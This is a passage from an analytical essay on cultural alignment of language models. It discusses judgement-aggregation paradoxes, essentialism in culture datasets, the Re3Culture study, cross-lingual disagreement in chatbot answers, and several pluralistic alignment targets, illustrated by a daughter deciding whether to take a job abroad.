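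The design is likely to inflate agreement within each country. The prompts steered the models towards a country, not different individuals in it, and the researchers took each model's most likely answer. A model that gives a typical Mexican's answer six times has followed the prompt, but its six rows of data will look like six Mexicans in complete agreement. Half of the models also belong to one family, Qwen. A fairer comparison would have each model answer as many different Mexicans. Ziaei did this with personas from 12 countries and found that instruction tuning and survey training left too little variation in the answers.

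The same design makes the negative results more striking, because nearly identical prompts should have raised agreement on every subject. On ethical values, such as whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality can be justified, the models' answers about a country were less consistent than those of the people who live there, even though those people often disagree.

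## Is a culture's set of values a coherent target for a model?

A culture's values are a coherent target only if the developer specifies whose judgements count, in which situations, and what the model should do when those people disagree. A developer who asks only for "Indonesian values" hasn't described anything a model could get right or wrong.

### What the target has to specify

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, give one of the more careful definitions. On their account, a model is aligned with a culture if its responses, across many culturally sensitive situations, match the distribution of value-based judgements among the members of a community. For every situation x and every possible judgement y, this means roughly:

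share of the model's responses to x that express y ≈ share of the community that judges y in x

The developer has to choose the community and the situations, and decide what counts as a judgement, such as a choice alone or a choice with reasons. Few studies state all three decisions explicitly. Pothugunta and Lalor point out that Durmus and colleagues acknowledged it was unclear what to do when people within a country disagree.

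Mistakes can arise as soon as someone tries to write down a culture's values as a single list for a model to apply. People often have this simpler target in mind.

### When majorities contradict themselves

Suppose a country consists of three equally large groups, and a researcher asks everyone about three statements. Everyone agrees that the third statement is true exactly when the first two are both true.

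| | Adult children must support their parents | Family duties come before a career | A daughter should turn down a job abroad if her parents need her support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group B | Yes | No | No |
| Group C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a country is divided equally into three groups. Group A believes that adults should support their parents and that family duties come before a career, so it concludes that a daughter should give up her career if her parents need her support. Group B agrees that adults should support their parents but doesn't put family duties before a career. Group C puts family duties first, but means duties to one's own children, and expects parents to live on their pensions. Each group's views are consistent, yet two thirds of the country accept each of Group A's two beliefs and two thirds reject the conclusion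 that follows from them. A model that learned the majority's answer to every question would therefore hold inconsistent views.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that this problem extends beyond one example. They considered methods for combining individual judgements on linked statements into a single set of group judgements, and set three conditions. The method must work for any consistent judgements people hold, count everyone equally, and settle each statement by the same rule, using only people's judgements on that statement. No method that meets all three conditions always produces a complete and consistent result. Majority voting meets them, so it must sometimes produce contradictory results. CultureLLM's training data has the same weakness, because Li and colleagues averaged each culture's answers one survey question at a time.

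The contradiction doesn't always arise. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that majority voting avoids it if people can be arranged in a line so that, for every statement, all those who accept it stand on one side of all those who reject it. If Group C rejected all three statements, the order A, B, C would work. The majority would then accept the first statement and reject the other two, which is the view of Group B, in the middle. On some subjects, people might line up this way from most to least traditional. The groups in the table can't form such a line. Only Group A accepts the conclusion, so it has to stand at one end. Whichever group is then in the middle rejects one of the first two statements, while the groups on both sides accept it.

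A better reply is that a model doesn't need a single set of group judgements. It can represent the three groups' views as three separate packages, each of them consistent. But then it has to learn the packages, and most tests only check one question at a time. Imagine a model that accepts each statement exactly as often as people do, but draws each answer independently. It accepts both of the first two statements with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the conclusion with probability 1/3. The probability that its answers contradict each other is:

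(4/9 × 2/3) + (5/9 × 1/3) = 13/27, or about 48 percent

A score that compares answers question by question, as the ones for GlobalOpinionQA do, would rate this model a perfect match.

### Who gets to describe the culture?

Another objection is that any profile of a culture treats it as more fixed and uniform than it is. Philosophers and anthropologists call this mistake essentialism, the belief that a group has an inner nature that all its true members share.

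Some projects build profiles by collecting statements from the internet in the form "in this group, this belief is widely accepted". Zhou and colleagues argue that this method can only collect stereotypes. They rely on indexicality, the linguistic term for how a word or habit points to a social group. Many people in the American Midwest call a fizzy drink "pop", so using the word is a sign that someone comes from there. The belief that Midwesterners say "pop" is separate knowledge, held by people who talk about Midwesterners. Online discussions of a culture mostly contain this second kind of knowledge. They record what the writers, who may be travellers describing their culture shock, thought was worth mentioning, and leave out norms that nobody thinks to mention.

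A culture's reputation can persist after the facts behind it have changed. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious and fond of sports, an image that goes back to the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in healthcare and higher education. Zhou and colleagues don't dismiss datasets that record such reputations, because reputations usually grow out of real patterns. But a model trained on these datasets learns how people talk about a culture, which may differ from how its members live.

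Members of a culture also argue about what belongs to it. Zhou and colleagues discuss an exchange from the work of linguist Norma Mendoza-Denton, in which a Latina high-school student challenges a rival in Spanish. The rival answers in English that the student's Spanish isn't good enough to use on her. Both girls treat Spanish as a mark of being Mexican, but they dispute who may claim it. A profile stating that their community values Spanish would be accurate but would leave out this dispute.

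The people in such disputes rarely have equal power. In a 1998 article in the journal *Hypatia*, the philosopher Uma Narayan argued that people with power in a community can label the changes they like as compatible with tradition and the changes they dislike as a betrayal of it. They may accept new technology without comment, for example, but call new freedoms for women a loss of culture. A model that learned the official version of a culture's values would reproduce the views of the more powerful side in every conversation.

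Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, accept much of this objection without giving up on cultural alignment. They compare culture to a fractal, a shape that shows new detail however far one zooms in, and conclude that no model can represent a whole culture. A developer should therefore choose a limited context and meet three conditions in it:

- The model has to represent the context well enough for its intended use.
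- It has to be able to produce "thick outputs", which reflect what an action means to people. A wink and a twitch are the same movement of the eyelid, but only the wink is a message.
- Each reply has to fit the cultural cues in the user's prompt.

Because of the last condition, Orlowski and colleagues hold that alignment is a property of single interactions, not of models. On this view, a particular reply to a Saudi student can suit her culture, but the claim that a model "is aligned with Saudi values" has no clear meaning. That position is hard for developers to act on, because they cannot check every conversation before releasing a model. They have to test a sample and generalise from it to a claim about the model.

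Zhou and colleagues suggest a more practical goal, localization instead of general cultural competence. A developer then has to say what the system is for and who will use it. A recipe app could suggest ingredients that are easy to find locally. A health chatbot might do better to ask patients about their beliefs than to guess, and its users' medical knowledge may matter more than their nationality. Somebody still decides which groups to serve, but the decision is explicit. Zhou and colleagues also surveyed 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that in 28 percent of them, researchers acknowledged that their stand-in for culture was too coarse to capture differences within a group.

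### When the user differs from the group

Even an accurate and current profile of a community may not fit the person using the chatbot, because people's values vary more within countries than between them. Telling a model which groups a user belongs to can also change its answers too much. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) cites research in which social identities shifted models' moral decisions substantially more than they shift people's, with the largest effect for political identities.

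Adapting the model to each user instead of to a culture isn't enough, according to Yao and colleagues, because it takes a lot of data about each person and because a person's own preferences don't settle what is appropriate in dealings with other people. The daughter with the job offer may not believe that she owes her parents support, but she would still benefit from advice that considers what her parents and siblings expect and how they might react if she left.

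This argument shows that a model needs information about a community's expectations, but not that it should adopt them. For example, a good adviser could explain exactly what the family will think and still help the daughter to leave.

### How Re3Culture samples people, situations and reasons

Yao and colleagues use a dataset called Re3Culture to argue for aligning models with the values of communities. They see community values as a necessary level between universal values, which ignore real differences between groups, and personal values, which ignore shared expectations.

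The researchers recruited more than 700 people, with at least 150 each from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They wanted people with long experience of their community, and judged this by a combination of nationality, ethnicity, place and length of residence, main language, family background and self-described identity. No single characteristic was enough. They spread each sample across ages, genders and locally important divisions, such as regions in China and ethnic groups in Singapore. They don't claim the samples exactly mirror the national populations.

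The situations came from real conversations with chatbots and from existing datasets. GPT-5.2 removed questions that facts alone could settle, then searched the web and removed those that seemed unrealistic. Further automatic checks kept only the questions that models answered differently when playing members of different cultures. Participants then rated each question on how important it was to their culture, how differently other cultures would answer it, and how realistic it was. They answered only those they rated at least 4 on all three.

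The researchers recorded participants' reasons by having them choose the values relevant to each question, rank them, and write a response guided by that ranking. Participants also listed responses that would be inappropriate. They gave both their own view and the view they believed their community expected. The dataset has responses to more than 6,000 questions.

The reasons behind an answer matter because people can agree on the answer and disagree about why. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first stressed accuracy and the second stressed public safety and social order. They might well disagree about a true story that could cause a panic, and a model that had learned only their shared answer couldn't predict that disagreement.

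Ordinary preference data contains little of this information. Yao and colleagues examined conversations about values or controversial subjects in PRISM, an earlier collection of people's choices between chatbot replies. They used a language model to sort people's explanations for their choices. Agreement with the reply's values came up in 11.4 percent of the explanations, and helpfulness in 55.7 percent. A developer who trains on such choices and calls the result cultural alignment may mostly be teaching the model to be helpful.

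The results support the claim that community membership matters, because a small random sample of a community's members gave a better estimate of its values than another community's answers did. But differences between demographic groups within a community were nearly as large as differences between communities (0.306 against 0.354 on Schwartz's values). Two features of the study probably narrow the gap between these figures. Splitting about 150 people by age or region leaves small groups, whose averages differ partly by chance. Also, three of the four communities are neighbours with a shared Confucian history, so a comparison with Nigeria or Sweden would probably show larger differences between communities.

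Another finding counts against the idea of one list of values per culture. The researchers used each participant's answers to Schwartz's questionnaire to predict which of two values the same person would rank higher in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A language model translated participants' own descriptions of their values into Schwartz's categories, and its errors would pull the figure towards 50. Even so, if a questionnaire predicts so poorly what the same person will put first in a concrete situation, a country's average answers are a weak basis for advice.

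Priorities also changed with the subject, so there is no single answer to whether the four communities "value conformity". Across the communities, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions of law, rights and justice (0.201 to 0.153), but gave self-direction much more weight on personal life choices (0.361 to 0.115).

When models played members of the four communities, their answers varied less than people's did. The models' answers were also nearly always closer to what participants thought their community expected than to participants' own views. Zhou and colleagues' argument predicts this, because text about a culture records its reputation. A developer who used models to generate a community's values would risk training on norms that many members no longer hold.

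Participants in Re3Culture answered only questions on which they expected their own culture to differ from others, so the four communities probably look more distinctive in this dataset than they would in a random sample of everyday conversations.

### Popular values and right values

Even a perfect description of a community's values would not show that a model should act on them. This limit applies to matching a population's answers, which *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) classes as a descriptive approach. For example, when the World Values Survey asked whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, Kenyans' average answer was well above "never". A model that reproduced the range of Kenyan answers when giving advice would sometimes tell a husband that beating his wife was justified.

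For some norms, wide acceptance is the reason to follow them. If Indonesian hosts open presents after the party, a guest who doesn't press them to open one straight away is being considerate only because everyone expects to wait. Wide acceptance doesn't justify norms about what one person may do to another in the same way, since the person harmed may never have agreed to them. A majority therefore has a good claim to decide when people open presents, but not whether a husband may hit his wife. Many questions, including the daughter's, involve both convention and possible harm, and people will disagree about which matters more.

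The objection also applies to every alternative. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* gives the example of a hospital assistant that helps a family decide how much risk an ageing parent should be allowed to take. The assistant's advice has to rest on some moral preference, and if nobody chooses one, it will rest on the model's default. A software company has no obvious right to settle this for a family in Jakarta, and its default may have less support there than the local view. So the objection limits what a majority may decide, but it doesn't give the developer the right to decide instead. Limits that apply in every country, such as OpenAI's, still need a justification that doesn't depend on how many people agree with them.

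### One question in two languages

A model that follows local judgements may give opposite answers to the same question in two languages. In *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe this as a conflict between the norm that a model must give the same answer in every language and the norm that it must agree with the ordinary judgements of each language's speakers.

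Mizumoto and colleagues use the example of knowing how to do something. In an earlier study by Mizumoto, people read about someone who had never skied but had learned about it from textbooks and videos. 68 percent of Japanese speakers said this person knew how to ski, compared with 19 percent of English speakers. In another story, someone gained the ability to sing well by artificial means, without any training. Only 17 percent of Japanese speakers said this person knew how to sing well, compared with 79 percent of English speakers. Mizumoto and colleagues attribute the difference to the meaning of the Japanese and English expressions, although the standard translations are correct.

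In 2024, Mizumoto and colleagues put these stories and two similar ones to four chatbots. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus consistently answered no to almost everything in both languages, which contradicted most Japanese speakers about skiing and most English speakers about singing. Microsoft's Copilot agreed with the local majority on both stories in both languages. Copilot and ChatGPT used the same model, GPT-4o, and the researchers think the companies' training policies probably explain the difference. It could also be an accident of training for other purposes, and each question was asked only five or ten times. When the researchers pointed out that Copilot's English and Japanese answers conflicted, it treated the conflict as an error rather than defending each answer as correct in its own language.

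Mizumoto and colleagues consider such conflicts more troubling than differences in values, because they concern whether a statement is true. But the meanings of words for values also vary between languages. *Language Unalignability* (2026) argues that some concepts have no faithful equivalent in another language, although its measure depends on the model used to represent the words. Suppose an Indonesian asks in both Indonesian and English whether she was disrespectful to her uncle. If the two languages' words for "disrespectful" cover different behaviour, the right answer could be "yes" in one language and "no" in the other.

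The researchers leave open which norm should take priority. In conversation, a model can often satisfy both by explaining what the word covers. Japanese and English speakers could probably both accept that the reader of ski manuals knows the technique but can't yet do it. The chatbots couldn't say this because the instructions allowed only "yes" or "no". The conflict is harder to avoid when a model has to make a decision, such as whether a post breaks a rule against disrespect.

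### Five targets for a model that must give one answer

Since one list of values won't work, researchers have proposed other targets. To see how they differ, suppose the daughter lives in the country with three equal groups and asks a chatbot whether to turn down the job abroad because her parents need her support.

| Target | What the model would tell her |
|---|---|
| Match the distribution of views | "Turn it down" in a third of conversations and "take it" in the others, at random |
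| Present the range of reasonable views | The argument for staying and the two different arguments for going |
| Follow only high-consensus norms | Nothing specific, because no answer has enough support |
| Adapt to the individual | Advice that fits her own aims, after asking what they are |
| Start from a local default that she can change | Advice based on a stated local assumption, such as that she should go but keep supporting her parents |

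*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gave the field its standard terms for several of these targets, including "distributional pluralism" for distributional alignment. This target suits researchers who want to simulate a population or try out a survey before asking real people. But if a model gave advice this way, its answers would be random, and the daughter could get the opposite answer by asking again. Always giving the most common answer would remove the randomness but bring back majority rule. Sorensen and colleagues add that a model that matched a population would repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. A general chatbot also has no obvious population to match, and nobody has collected human answers to most open-ended questions.

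Yao and colleagues also define cultural alignment in terms of distributions. Their definition can describe how a model should respond across a whole community of users, but not what it should say to one of them, so the answer each user gets is still left to chance.

Sorensen and colleagues call a model Overton-pluralistic if it presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, such as safety rules. To find the reasonable answers, a developer could survey people, group similar answers and drop those below a minimum level of support.

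The way a developer groups arguments can decide which ones the model includes. With a minimum of 40 percent support, the reply to the daughter would omit the argument for staying, because only a third of the country accepts it. If the developer counted the two arguments for going as separate views, they would also fall below the minimum, and the reply would contain no arguments at all. A very low minimum creates false balance, because a fringe view appears beside a common one as if they were equal. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that the models of the time were bad at this.

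Later work has made the range of views easier to produce. Modular Pluralism, a system from 2024, combined a general model with several community-specific ones and needed another model to summarise their output. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives. Neither approach helps when the model has to act. For example, an assistant that manages the daughter's email can't both accept the job and decline it.

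Following only high-consensus norms avoids contradictions if the threshold is high enough. Suppose more than two thirds of people accept each of three statements. Then fewer than a third reject each statement, so at least one person must accept all three. If that person's views are consistent, the three statements are too. The majorities in the table were exactly two thirds, which is just too low. For n linked statements, each majority must exceed 1 − 1/n, which is 90 percent for ten statements.

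The values test by Chen and colleagues gives a concrete version of this target. Where there is a global or regional consensus, an acceptable answer must support the accepted view without excusing misconduct or leaving out information to steer the reader. On disputed issues, it must respect local law and cultural feelings and include the important perspectives. These requirements can conflict when local law forbids stating one of those perspectives.

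A high threshold also gives the model the least guidance on the questions people most want advice about. In the daughter's case, it could only give no answer or fall back on its default. Pothugunta and Lalor measured consensus inflation, so a developer who relied on a model to identify the consensus would overestimate it on many subjects. Filtering human answers for agreement, as DVMap did, works only where enough people share a profile. The moral objection is also strongest here, because when nearly everyone condemns a group, that condemnation is a very strong consensus.

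Adapting to the individual is a form of what Sorensen and colleagues call steerable pluralism, in which a model faithfully reflects a perspective that someone specifies. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes both cultural alignment and personalization as steerable pluralism, because both steer a model towards a particular perspective, whether a group's or the user's. Adapting to the individual has a clear advantage in the daughter's case, since the decision is hers. But the model has to learn enough about her to be useful, and her parents, who will also live with the result, aren't in the conversation. A developer must also decide which perspectives are off limits. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels hide differences among the people they describe, so a model that knows only that she is Indonesian hasn't adapted to her.

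A local default that users can change tries to combine the group with the individual. The model begins with what is common in the user's community and revises it as the user talks. Suppose 60 percent of people in a country want family advice that puts harmony first, and 40 percent want advice to speak plainly. A user mentions that he has already spent a year being patient with his relatives, and people who want to speak plainly are three times as likely to say this. The odds that he wants advice about harmony fall from 60:40 to:

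(60/40) × (1/3) = 0.5, or a probability of about 33 percent

One relevant sentence from the user has outweighed his nationality.

Somebody still has to write the default, which brings back the aggregation problem. In the daughter's country, a model would advise her to stay if its default were built from the first two statements, but to go if it were built from the majority's view of the conclusion. The default also treats users unequally. People who share the common view get suitable advice without doing anything, while others have to know that they can change the default and be willing to explain why they want to. That explanation could be dangerous for a gay man in a country that punishes sex between men.
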